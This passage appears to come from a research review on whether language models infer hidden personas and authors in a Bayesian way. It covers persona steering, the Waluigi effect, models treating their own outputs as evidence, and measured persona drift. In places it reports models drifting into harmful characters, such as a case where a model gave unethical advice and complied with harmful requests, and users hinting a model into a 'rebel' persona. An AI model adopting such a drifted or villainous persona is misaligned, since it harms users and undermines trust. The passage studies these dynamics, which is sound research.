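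The fit is still informative, because four parameters account for 725 averaged values per persona, and the effects of examples and steering add in log odds over a wide range. The data would not fit a theory in which steering works only when the prompt contains no examples, or in which examples overwrite the effect of steering.

### Whether distinctive answers count for more

Both formulas treat all examples of a persona as equally informative, whereas Bayes' rule gives more weight to distinctive ones. Choi and Li also selected examples by their likelihood ratio, and those results are relevant to this difference.

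Llama-2 gave the persona's answer 72.1% of the time when they selected its three examples by likelihood under the fine-tuned persona model alone, and 71.8% when they used likelihood under the original model alone. Selecting by the ratio of the two gave 88.1%, so the comparison matters much more than either likelihood alone. In another experiment, ten random examples gave 87.9%, almost the same as the three selected by the ratio. For the persona "interest in literature", the ratio favoured long, specific statements, such as one about enjoying conversations on what poems mean, while the likelihoods alone favoured short ones, such as "Books are an important part of my life."

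Choosing statements similar to the test question was nearly as good, at 84.6%, and doesn't depend on a theory of personas. The fine-tuned persona model is also an imperfect measure of the persona, because it was trained on statements the persona would reject as well as ones it would accept. When Choi and Li used only statements the persona would accept, three random examples gave 91.5% and choosing by likelihood ratio gave 93.1%, so most of the advantage over random choice disappeared.

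This experiment doesn't measure whether the effects of the examples add up. A stronger test would combine the two approaches by estimating the log likelihood ratio of each answer in advance, adding up the ratios for a prompt, and checking whether the model's log odds rise by that total. This would replace γ and α with measured quantities and leave only the prior to fit. It would also show whether five distinctive answers have the same effect as twenty bland ones with the same total.

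### Larger models and other kinds of evidence

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B, and the correlation was again 0.98. It began to match the personas after only a few examples, so it may extract more evidence from each answer or start with higher priors. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that a model already tends to claim, such as an interest in science. It was 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which Llama-3.1-8B had to learn scrambled labels for the tone of financial news. This suggests that the formula describes in-context learning in general.

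For current frontier models, the closest evidence concerns scientific hypotheses. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reveals 16 pieces of evidence to a model one at a time and adds up the changes in its log odds. By the end, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off had raised the odds of the true answer by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and Claude Opus 5 by a factor of about 1.4. The same evidence therefore changed Qwen3's log odds about three times as much. Both models can be updating by the right amount only if they assign it different reliability. The larger change could come from overreacting to weak evidence, so it is not necessarily better.

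A different departure from Bayes' rule would not show up in a curve fitted to a single persona. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that when a model reads evidence about a factual question,

final log odds = (1 + a) × prior log odds + effect of the evidence

This a is unrelated to the steering parameter. For an ideal Bayesian it is zero, so evidence adds to the prior without rescaling it. Suppose two personas have prior log odds of −6 and −2, and the evidence for each is worth 4. A Bayesian ends at −2 and 2. If a is −0.5, the prior log odds are halved and the results are 1 and 3, so the model would adopt an improbable persona on too little evidence. Bigelow and colleagues fit b separately for each persona, so the fitted values could compensate for this error and hide it. To detect it, a researcher would have to measure the prior before showing the model any examples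 and use the same evidence for several personas.

The restriction to two hypotheses is easier to relax. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses three personas from the same collection of statements and describes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as a mixture of three persona directions, with weights that sum to one. As the number of statements from one persona rose from 0 to 128, that persona's weight rose from 1/3 to 0.95. The result was similar on Qwen2.5-7B. If these weights were a posterior, the persona's log odds against the other two would have risen very slowly, by only 3.6 over 128 statements. But nobody knows the correct posterior for these prompts, and Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative.

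Most evidence about a writer comes from ordinary prose rather than questionnaires. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures a model's average surprisal on text that it wrote in a particular role. The average is low from the start if the prompt specifies that role, but if the prompt specifies a different one, the average starts high and falls towards the same level as the text goes on. The paper speculates that the model's posterior is moving from the Assistant to the role.

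The direction of the change fits this reading, but the speed is hard to judge from a running average. If each of the first ten tokens adds 2 units of extra log loss and later tokens add none, the average extra loss is still 0.2 after 100 tokens, even though the model identified the role after ten. The total extra loss would be a better test. Under the limit Zhang and colleagues derived, a Bayesian predictor that gives the role a prior of one in a thousand can lose at most 6.9 units more in total than one that knew the role from the start. If the total kept growing with the length of the text, no fixed prior could explain the result.

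### From one questionnaire to untested traits

In all the questionnaire experiments, the examples and the test question concern the same trait. A model that has read thirty answers from a narcissist and then answers another question about narcissism may have inferred what the person is like, or only how to answer questions about narcissism. Arora, Choi, Bigelow, Yan and their co-workers also all took their persona statements from a single collection, which Perez and others generated with language models. Such statements may be more uniform than what real people say about themselves.

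The persona theory's prediction about traits that go together can be made precise for these curves. Suppose that the usual Assistant gives a callous answer to 10% of the questions about other people's suffering, and a narcissist to 40%. If a model's belief in the narcissist has reached p after N examples about narcissism, the chance of a callous answer should be

0.1 + (0.4 − 0.1)p

The callousness curve has a much lower ceiling than the narcissism curve, but both should reach their halfway points at the same number of examples, because the same belief drives both. If callousness rose much later than narcissism, or didn't rise at all, a single hidden person would not explain the two curves. Steering towards narcissism should also shift both halfway points by the same number of examples. None of these studies plots the two curves together.

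The closest experiments test whether one kind of bad behaviour in a prompt makes a model behave badly on unrelated, harmless questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that this depends on whether the prompt presents the content as something to continue. The paper points out that worked examples give a model a pattern to continue, documents give it claims to evaluate, and earlier Assistant turns show how the Assistant has behaved. A Bayesian should also distinguish these cases, because a harmful passage in a quoted document is about equally likely whether the Assistant is good or bad. Its likelihood ratio is therefore near one, while the same passage in the Assistant's own turn is strong evidence about the Assistant.

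The effect of framing is therefore consistent with inference about a character, but also with a simpler explanation, that models continue whatever pattern they are prompted to continue. The two explanations predict different behavior once the examples stop and the prompt no longer calls for a continuation. A belief about the Assistant's character should keep affecting its answers, whereas a tendency to continue the pattern should fade.

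## What happens when a model conditions on its own text

A model writes the Assistant's earlier turns and then uses them as evidence about the Assistant's character. A mistake in those turns makes a careless character more likely, and a careless character makes more mistakes. In an exact Bayesian mixture, this feedback does not gradually ruin a good character.

### How a mixture settles on one author

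If a model makes the same predictions as the reader in the two-author example and samples each statement it writes from those predictions, its probability for the careful author A stays at 0.9 on average, as in the drift test.

Individual texts move away from the average. Drawing statements one at a time from the mixture gives every complete text the same probability as choosing one author at the start to write all of it. Nine texts in ten therefore read like A's work and one in ten like B's. In the texts that read like A's, the log odds of A rise by an average of 0.95 × 0.865 − 0.05 × 2.485 = 0.70 per statement. In the others they fall by an average of 1.15. After ten statements the log odds average about 9 in the first case and −9 in the second, so the model usually gives one author or the other almost all the probability.

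Kim and colleagues cite a theorem by Joseph Doob that guarantees this settling. A probability that stays the same on average must converge, because it always lies between 0 and 1. Here it converges to 1 in some texts and to 0 in the rest. Its average stays at 0.9, so 90% of texts must converge to 1. The chance that a text settles on B is therefore 0.1, B's starting weight, however long the text becomes.

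The same reasoning bounds the chance of a late reversal. If B's probability is now p, the chance that it will ever reach a higher value q is at most p/q. After three true statements B's probability is 0.008, so the chance that it ever rises to 0.5, equal to A's, is at most 0.008/0.5 = 0.016.

### The Waluigi effect

In 2023, Nardo argued that well-behaved characters tend to turn into their opposites. The argument is known as the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. It combines a claim about the prior with a claim about evidence.

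Under the model's prior, describing a hero may also make a villain more likely, because stories often pair a hero with someone who has the opposite traits, and some villains pose as heroes. A prompt that insists that an assistant is perfectly honest may therefore resemble the opening of a story about a dishonest assistant.

The claim about evidence depends on rude characters sometimes being polite, while polite characters are never rude. A polite reply is therefore compatible with both, but a single rude reply permanently rules out the polite character. Nardo concluded that the villain is an attractor, a state that conversations enter and do not leave. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and did not become polite again.

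The claim about the prior may well be right, and the arithmetic of mixtures doesn't rule it out. The claim about evidence fails for an exact mixture. Suppose the villain has a starting probability of 0.1 and is rude in half of its replies, while the hero is never rude. Each polite reply halves the villain's odds, so after ten of them the villain's probability has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.0001. The chance that a rude reply ever appears is 0.1. A rude reply shows for certain that the character is the villain, but it is rare, and on average the many small updates from polite replies balance it exactly.

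Good replies don't lower the probability of a villain who behaves perfectly until a late plot twist. The character can therefore suddenly turn bad after a hundred good replies, but this still happens in only one text out of ten. Nardo later conceded that the change is not inevitable.

### What could bring the drift back

The balance is exact only if the model samples from its own predictions, and many chat products don't. They use a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales. Treating each statement in the two-author example as a single draw gives these results:

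| Temperature | Chance that the next statement is true | Average P(A) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.986 | 0.948 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.821 |

At a temperature of 2, the model makes false statements more often than it predicts and then treats each one as evidence for B, so the average drifts towards the careless author. A temperature of 0.5 has the opposite effect, because it suppresses the rare false statements that would have favoured B. A low temperature is therefore a poor explanation for a model shifting from a good character to a bad one.

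A short memory could also restore the drift. Suppose a model can see only its last ten replies. However long the hero has been polite, the villain's probability never falls below about 0.0001, and each new reply has about a one in 18,000 chance of being rude. If a villain stays rude after the first rude reply, the character will eventually become rude and stay rude. That is too slow to matter in an ordinary conversation, but if the villain starts out rude in only a tenth of replies, politeness is weaker evidence that the character is the hero, and the chance rises to about one in 270 per reply. Real models may forget replies that are still in their context windows, since Gupta and colleagues found that they gave less weight to older coin flips.

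Characters in stories also change. A Bayesian's belief about a fixed fact cannot drift on average, but a belief about a character's present state can, because the state itself may change. If a good character has a 2% chance of turning bad at each reply, and bad characters never reform, the probability that the character is still good falls on average from 0.9 to 0.5 in 29 replies. A model that predicted this decline would be predicting such stories correctly. The Waluigi effect would then depend on whether characters in the training text turn bad more often than they reform, and developers could shift that balance by adding dialogues in which the Assistant recovers from a lapse.

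A user's messages can move the average probability of a persona in any direction, because the model does not choose them. Suppose a user keeps hinting that the Assistant is secretly a rebel, and each hint is three times as likely in a transcript where that is true. Seven hints raise the rebel's probability from 0.001 to 0.69, even if the model updates correctly.

### When a model mistakes its own choices for evidence

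A belief can stay the same on average and still be wrong. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

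Now the model has to choose, and it picks box 1 at random. It then conditions on that choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. The correct probability is still 0.5, because a random choice gives no evidence about where the prize is. Across many runs, the model's probability for box 1 goes to 1 half the time and to 0 the other half, so it averages 0.5. The model would therefore pass the drift test even though its certainty is unjustified in every run.

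Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and trace it to the difference between observing an action and performing it. The hidden location, θ, determines which box the expert opens, so watching the expert reveals θ. A choice made without knowing θ reveals nothing about it. If a is the action, o is its outcome and do(a) means that the model chose the action itself, the two posteriors are

after observing the expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

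after acting: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The second formula omits the factor P(a | θ), so a model can learn about θ from the results of its actions but not from having taken them.

They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that treats its own choices as the expert's can become more confident that a machine is the best even after losing on it. Choosing the machine multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by six, and losing divides them by only three, so the odds double. In two of three sample runs of 20 plays, this model got stuck on a wrong machine. A model that used the formula for acting was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of its three runs. Three runs are only an illustration,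 but the arithmetic explains the result.

In a dialogue, the model's actions are its words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and repeats its first answer when asked again. People who say what is on a menu usually know. A model that learned from their text may therefore treat its own guess as evidence that the guess is true.

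This is a mistake when the hidden variable doesn't depend on what the model writes, as with the menu. But a fictional author or character does depend on the text, and Marks and colleagues regard the Assistant as roughly a character in a story that the model generates. If a model ignored its own statements when inferring the author, P(A) would stay at 0.9 even after the model wrote ten falsehoods in a row, and no consistent character would emerge. A model should therefore treat its own words as evidence about the character it is writing, but not about the world outside the text. These inferences are hard to separate, because a confident statement that a dish is on the menu suggests both that the speaker is well informed and that the dish is there.

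To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose a change to the training that they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do and then acts on a sample from that prediction. The expert, who can see θ, then reveals the ideal action, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Since the model's action carries no information about θ during training, the model learns not to treat it as evidence.

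This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recordings of an expert are generally not enough, because once the model does something the expert didn't, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Language is harder still, because any token might come from the user or from the model, so a network would have to learn to handle each token in both forms. With only two possible symbols, a three-token context has 8 versions, or 64 if the network must also track who produced each token. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible when the context already reveals the hidden facts, as it would if the prompt included the menu.

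### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Language models become less accurate after reading their own errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models long tasks and planted errors in the record of their earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Among models that did not reason at length before answering, larger ones were no more resistant to this effect. A Bayesian predictor that inferred a careless author from the errors would also become less accurate.

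Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for a result from *Pigeonholing* (2026), which put randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into the Assistant's earlier turns. Models often repeated those answers, and seeing earlier answers made them more confident even when the answers were wrong. A reader who had inferred a careless author should become less sure what the author will say next. Greater confidence in a planted answer looks more like the restaurant chatbot's self-delusion, or like copying.

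Researchers chose the errors in both experiments, so the results show how models respond to a record containing errors, but not how often models would produce one on their own.

### Measured drift in conversations

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements of drift away from the Assistant. They tracked three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, along a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. Frontier models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and each conversation lasted up to 15 turns.

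All three models drifted well away from their usual position in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, but stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing. The pattern held for all three simulated users. If reading its own replies were enough to move a model away from the Assistant persona, the models should have drifted in the coding conversations too. The difference between subjects suggests that the user's messages cause the drift.

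Lu and colleagues also found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position along the direction, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. These results fit poorly with a theory of accumulating evidence, because for an ideal Bayesian a new message determines the change in the log odds, while the total depends on the whole conversation. The models seem to have responded mainly to the current request.

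There are two reasons for caution. The position may partly reflect the kind of text the user asked for, such as a checklist or a poem, rather than a belief about character. Messages in the same conversation also resemble each other, so the latest one carries some information about the earlier ones.

One of their case studies is evidence against irreversible collapse. When prompted to play a broker of inside information, Qwen 3 32B moved far from the Assistant persona and gave unethical advice. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it back into the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, the model refused in half of the samples, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

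Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated their users and tested no frontier models. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real sessions with coding agents. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual Assistant. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

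On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. The change was mild. A typical drifted answer named Python as a favourite language, where the usual Assistant would have said it had no preferences. The drop often appeared by the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects.

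Ding and colleagues restored the usual Assistant in nearly all the models they tested with one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected style. Their control experiments suggest that the interruption itself caused part of the recovery. An early change followed by a plateau looks like a mixture settling on one character, but after a thousand turns of evidence for that character, the mixture should have been much harder to reverse. The models seem instead to have adopted a manner that suited the kind of text in front of them, and dropped it when the text changed.

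Models can also drift back towards the Assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises studies in which models gradually lost a role or rule that a prompt had given them. In one, by Li and others, significant drift appeared within eight rounds of conversation. In another, models stopped following the user's constraints and returned to their default behaviour. Li and others suggest that the network's attention to the opening instructions weakens as the conversation grows. That would be inexact updating, because an instruction meant to last does not become weaker evidence with age. A return to the default also differs from the Waluigi effect, which predicts a turn to the opposite of the assigned character.

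Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, removed the human user by having pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies started similar to those of other models but ended in a region typical of that model. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in comparable regions. If a model were an exact mixture of characters, repeated runs should end on different characters, in proportion to their starting weights. The consistent endings suggest either that one character had most of the weight from the start or that the model drifts systematically.

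The most striking case Ko and Geiping cite comes from a 2025 Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. If a mystical character had a starting weight of 0.01, an exact mixture would settle on it in only 1% of texts. But that limit applies when one model writes both sides from its own predictions. Here each copy received the other's replies as user messages, and an effusive Assistant doesn't write like a typical user. Two copies can therefore push each other away from their usual character, as a human user might. Ko and Geiping mention a proposed mechanism of this kind, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies.

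In debates between different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Unequal priors could produce this pattern, because a model whose prior puts nearly all its probability on one character needs more evidence to shift away from it.

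## Whether models track who is writing or speaking

In Ko and Geiping's debates, models could have drifted towards Claude Haiku's style without inferring who they were debating. The test of whether a model has inferred a source, and not only a style or a topic, is whether its predictions carry over to subjects the source has not yet mentioned, as described earlier. For example, a model can predict more of a pirate's odd spelling from the spelling alone, but it needs some representation of the pirate to predict his opinion of customs officers.

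### Truthfulness across subjects

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, applied this test to truthfulness. They assume the hidden variable has two levels. Each text comes from an agent, such as the BBC or a conspiracy website, and agents belong to groups, called personas, whose members share beliefs and habits. No agent is right about everything, so a model can learn a general notion of truth only by linking agents that are reliable on different subjects, perhaps through a shared formal style. As with carelessness about chemistry and history, a true statement about medicine then makes a true statement about law more likely only if writers who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on the other.

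Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model's internal state can be used to predict, before the model answers a question, if the answer will be true. They gave Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions that Lin, Hilton and Evans compiled, and had another model judge the answers. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the verdict from Alpaca's activations while it read the question. The classifier did no better than guessing on the opening instruction, which was the same for every question, but improved as Alpaca read more of the question. It also beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories, so it was not relying on topic alone.

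The classifier does only slightly better than always predicting a false answer. Joshi and colleagues put its accuracy at no more than about 70%, and always predicting a false answer would be right about 61% of the time, since Alpaca answered only 39% of questions truthfully in their later tests. The activations may also reflect how hard the question is. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the classifier picks up style or a false assumption in the question. A Bayesian would treat both as evidence about the kind of text the question comes from, but a question built on a false assumption is also easier to get wrong.

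Their second experiment tests carry-over more directly. They fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about climate. The table gives the percentage of true answers, including on a second set of misconceptions from a different benchmark. The human judges were the researchers themselves.

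| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Second set, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (ordinary quiz questions) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (ordinary search questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The two control rows suggest that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The effect also appeared in categories that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning, and training on a fifth of the questions was enough to produce the full effect. Alpaca evidently already had the true answers and needed little training to give them.

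It is less clear that Alpaca had learned to answer as a truthful person would. As Joshi and colleagues note, the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no", so a model could score well by contradicting whatever it is asked. On the second set, true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error. False answers lowered it by 23 points, which is hard to explain by chance. So there is better evidence that untruthfulness carries over to new questions than that truthfulness does.

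### Reliable and unreliable calculators

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on equations written by artificial agents to test whether groups in the training data matter. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, if "op" truly meant addition but an agent took it for subtraction, the agent would give 1 as the answer to "3 op 2" instead of 5. Reliable agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and unreliable agents used it at most 20% of the time.

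In one experiment, agents A, B and C used all four operators, while D, E, F and G used only three. D was unreliable on those three, G was reliable, and E and F were mixed. The researchers then had the network complete equations in which D to G used the fourth operator. In one version of the data, A and B were reliable on every operator and C on none, and the network predicted that G would be right and D wrong. In the other version, A, B and C were each right about a different pair of operators, so there was no generally truthful group. The network showed no clear pattern and predicted that G, the most truthful agent, would be wrong.

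This second result is roughly what good inference would produce, although it looks like a failure. The training agent most similar to G was wrong about the fourth operator, and the data contained no evidence that agents who are right about some operators tend to be right about others. The network generalized a trait to a new operator when the training data made that reasonable.

Joshi and colleagues also applied linear classifiers to the network's activations just before the answer. The classifiers recovered the true result with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the agent, and the false result with 79% to 96%. Classifiers for the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The network seems to compute both results and then select one according to the agent. This is consistent with a Bayesian mixture, which needs a prediction from every hypothesis before it can weight them, but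 a network that picked one agent type outright would need the same two results.

The experiment doesn't test the hardest part of the persona theory, which is working out who is writing. Every equation began with a token naming the agent, so the network only had to learn what each agent was like.

### Learning which sources to believe

A source's reliability can also affect what a model learns in training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) marked two sources with random strings of letters. Each source supplied definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", where "xyz" is a made-up alias. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that agreed with every definition from the first source and contradicted every definition from the second.

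After fine-tuning Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on this material, the researchers fine-tuned it again on new definitions from both sources, this time without any questions. Although all the new definitions were correct, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random strings. It disappeared when each source had been right half the time, as expected if the effect depended on the sources' past reliability.

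One result does not fit Bayesian inference well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions from this unknown source than on those from the reliable one, although a sensible reader would trust an unknown source less than one with a perfect record. They say they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained on all the data together, the model did better on definitions from the reliable source.

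The mechanism may have little to do with inferring sources. When the model answered a question about an alias, linear classifiers couldn't recover from its activations which source had defined it, so the model probably doesn't retrieve the source and then use it to assess the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first round of training left the weights in a state where gradient updates on the reliable source's definitions also improve answers to related questions. They found a similar effect in an image-recognition network trained on pictures of digits. "Trust" here means how much a training example changes later answers, and a network can show it without representing a person.

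### Inferring facts about writers and users

Text seldom labels its source, but it contains many clues. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

Researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. Given the comments alone, GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. These percentages measure agreement with the human labellers, who could also see which forums the comments came from, not with verified facts about the writers.

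Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to delete places, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the tested attributes, its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the labels that the researchers had found easiest to infer, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on those of medium difficulty. The model could therefore often use indirect clues, such as regional slang, when the explicit ones were missing. All nine models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

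But Staab and colleagues asked the models for the attributes directly. A model can associate hook turns with Melbourne without using the writer's location to predict what the writer will say next. To support the persona theory, an experiment would also have to show that the comment about the hook turn makes the model assign a higher probability to the same writer describing December as hot, even when the prompt doesn't ask about location.

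Chatbots also appear to hold information about their users. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a dashboard that shows a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's attributes, which all start as "unknown". One version lets users change the estimates. In the user study, the estimates of age, gender and education became steadily more accurate on average over the conversation for men but improved little for women, whose gender and education the system often got wrong.

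If the estimates for women barely improve, a prior that favours men is not enough to explain it, because a few informative messages should outweigh that prior. Either the messages contained little evidence or the system used it incorrectly. Such an error could lie in the chatbot or in the method that reads its activations.

### From a person's posts to new situations

Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, come closer to a test of carry-over in real people. They represent each person by a list of 128 numbers, z, which a small adapter turns into 24 artificial tokens placed before the prompt. The language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, stays fixed. For a new person, an encoder makes a first guess at z from the person's posts, and gradient descent then refines it by minimising

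average of −log p(post | z) + λ‖z‖²

The first term is the log loss on the person's own posts, and the second penalises large values of z. A normal prior centred on zero would add a penalty of the same form, so the procedure resembles a search for the most probable z given the posts. (In an exact posterior the evidence would be a sum over posts, not an average, and would outweigh the prior as posts accumulated.)

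With z in place, the model answered eight everyday questions, such as how it would react if someone cancelled a plan at the last minute. A scorer trained on human writing then estimated the person's personality from the answers. The researchers compared these estimates with the self-reported Myers-Briggs types of 120 people. They measured the probability that the scorer ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance.

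| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The person's refined z | 0.754 |
| The encoder's first guess at z | 0.649 |
| Five of the person's posts in the prompt | 0.592 |
| Another person's z | 0.499 |
| Nothing | 0.528 |

Only the right person's z carried something over to situations outside the posts. That may partly be a writing style more common among some types than others, since the scorer relies on the wording of the answers. The results were much weaker for two other groups, whose personality data came from Big Five tests. Refining z lowered the score from 0.579 to 0.563 in one group and the correlation from 0.204 to 0.135 in the other.

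The third row matters most for the Bayesian account because it is the only one where the model had to infer the person by reading. The model did little better than chance. The comparison is uneven, since five posts contain less evidence than the larger set used to produce z, and the model has only 3 billion parameters. Still, most of the inference in this experiment happened outside the language model, in the encoder and the gradient descent. Cho and Cheong show that a fixed model can write somewhat like a particular person once a separate process has found the right input.

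If a model infers one person, its answers about that person should also fit together. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for 16 kinds of judgement or decision about each of 500 cases, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The method could be adapted to test whether a single estimate of a writer's honesty explains a model's predictions about that writer on medicine, money and history.

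### Personas asked whether they wrote a text

The cross-persona study in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* tests whether a model recognises authors rather than attributes. Asvin G. told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to play each of 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon, and summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each. The model then read the summaries as each character, and as the ordinary Assistant, and was asked whether it had written them.

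The results form a matrix with 23 evaluators and 22 writers. Each entry, Ev(g; e), is the average probability that evaluator e claims a text by writer g. Characters claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78, and each claimed its own text at least as readily as any other evaluator did. Plain characters such as the librarian, the professor and the Assistant tended to claim one another's work, as did colourful ones such as the pirate, the poet and the dragon. Characters in one group rarely claimed work from the other.

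The matrix was asymmetric among the colourful characters, though it should be roughly symmetric if characters claimed whatever resembled their own style. Ev(dragon; pirate) is 0.97 and Ev(pirate; dragon) is 0.30, so by the paper's definition the pirate claimed nearly all of the dragon's summaries, while the dragon rejected most of the pirate's.

The paper's explanation is that a colourful character compares itself with the Assistant rather than with the true writer. Suppose a summary by the dragon has a log probability of −40 under the dragon, −50 under the pirate and −80 under the Assistant. Compared with the dragon, the pirate has odds of about 22,000 to one against it. But the summary is 30 log units more probable under the pirate than under the Assistant, so the pirate should claim it. The dragon won't necessarily claim the pirate's summaries. If one has a log probability of −60 under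 the dragon and −58 under the Assistant, the dragon should disown it.

To test this, Asvin G. measured how uncertain the model's predictions were as it read each summary in each role. With H for the average entropy per token, two differences could predict whether evaluator e claims a text by writer g:

comparison with the writer: H_e(text) − H_g(text)

comparison with the Assistant: H_Assistant(text) − H_e(text)

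Comparison with the writer worked well for plain evaluators. For the professor, its correlation with the claims was −0.81. It failed for the most colourful evaluators, for whom comparison with the Assistant worked much better. Asvin G. also tried each of the 22 characters in the Assistant's place. The Assistant was among the three best of the 23 possible references for seven of the eight most colourful evaluators.

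The paper calls it a "plausible hypothesis" that the model performs a likelihood-ratio test against the Assistant, and says that no experiment identified the circuit responsible. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model. When Asvin G. left out one evaluator at a time and predicted its claims from a rule fitted to the others, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.47, so the rule has some predictive power but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

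Entropy is also an imperfect substitute for likelihood, because it measures how uncertain a prediction is, not whether it came true. A forecaster who is 99% sure of rain has low entropy even on a dry day. A direct test would use the log probabilities of the words in each summary. Interventions on the model had mixed results. Pushing its activations along a direction linked to entropy moved the model's claims of authorship across almost the whole range, but mainly when the push was applied to the text before the summary. A strong push in either direction on the summary itself made the model deny writing even its own summaries.

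Even if the hypothesis is right, the model falls short of an ideal Bayesian, which would consider every candidate when asked who wrote a text, including the dragon and the poet, rather than only the current character and the Assistant. Asvin G. suggests that a persona prompt shifts the model's activations away from the Assistant's, so that the model can easily consider only these two, but the paper doesn't test this. The experiment also doesn't test whether the result carries over to new subjects. All the characters summarised the same articles, so the model could have judged authorship by style alone.

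### Telling speakers apart

In a conversation, a model has to assign each statement to a speaker before it can learn anything about that speaker. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) studied this in three audio language models, which combine a text model with a component that processes sound. Each recording had six people reading in turn, and the model had to describe what one of them talked about. Without help, the models described the right speaker's topic on 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

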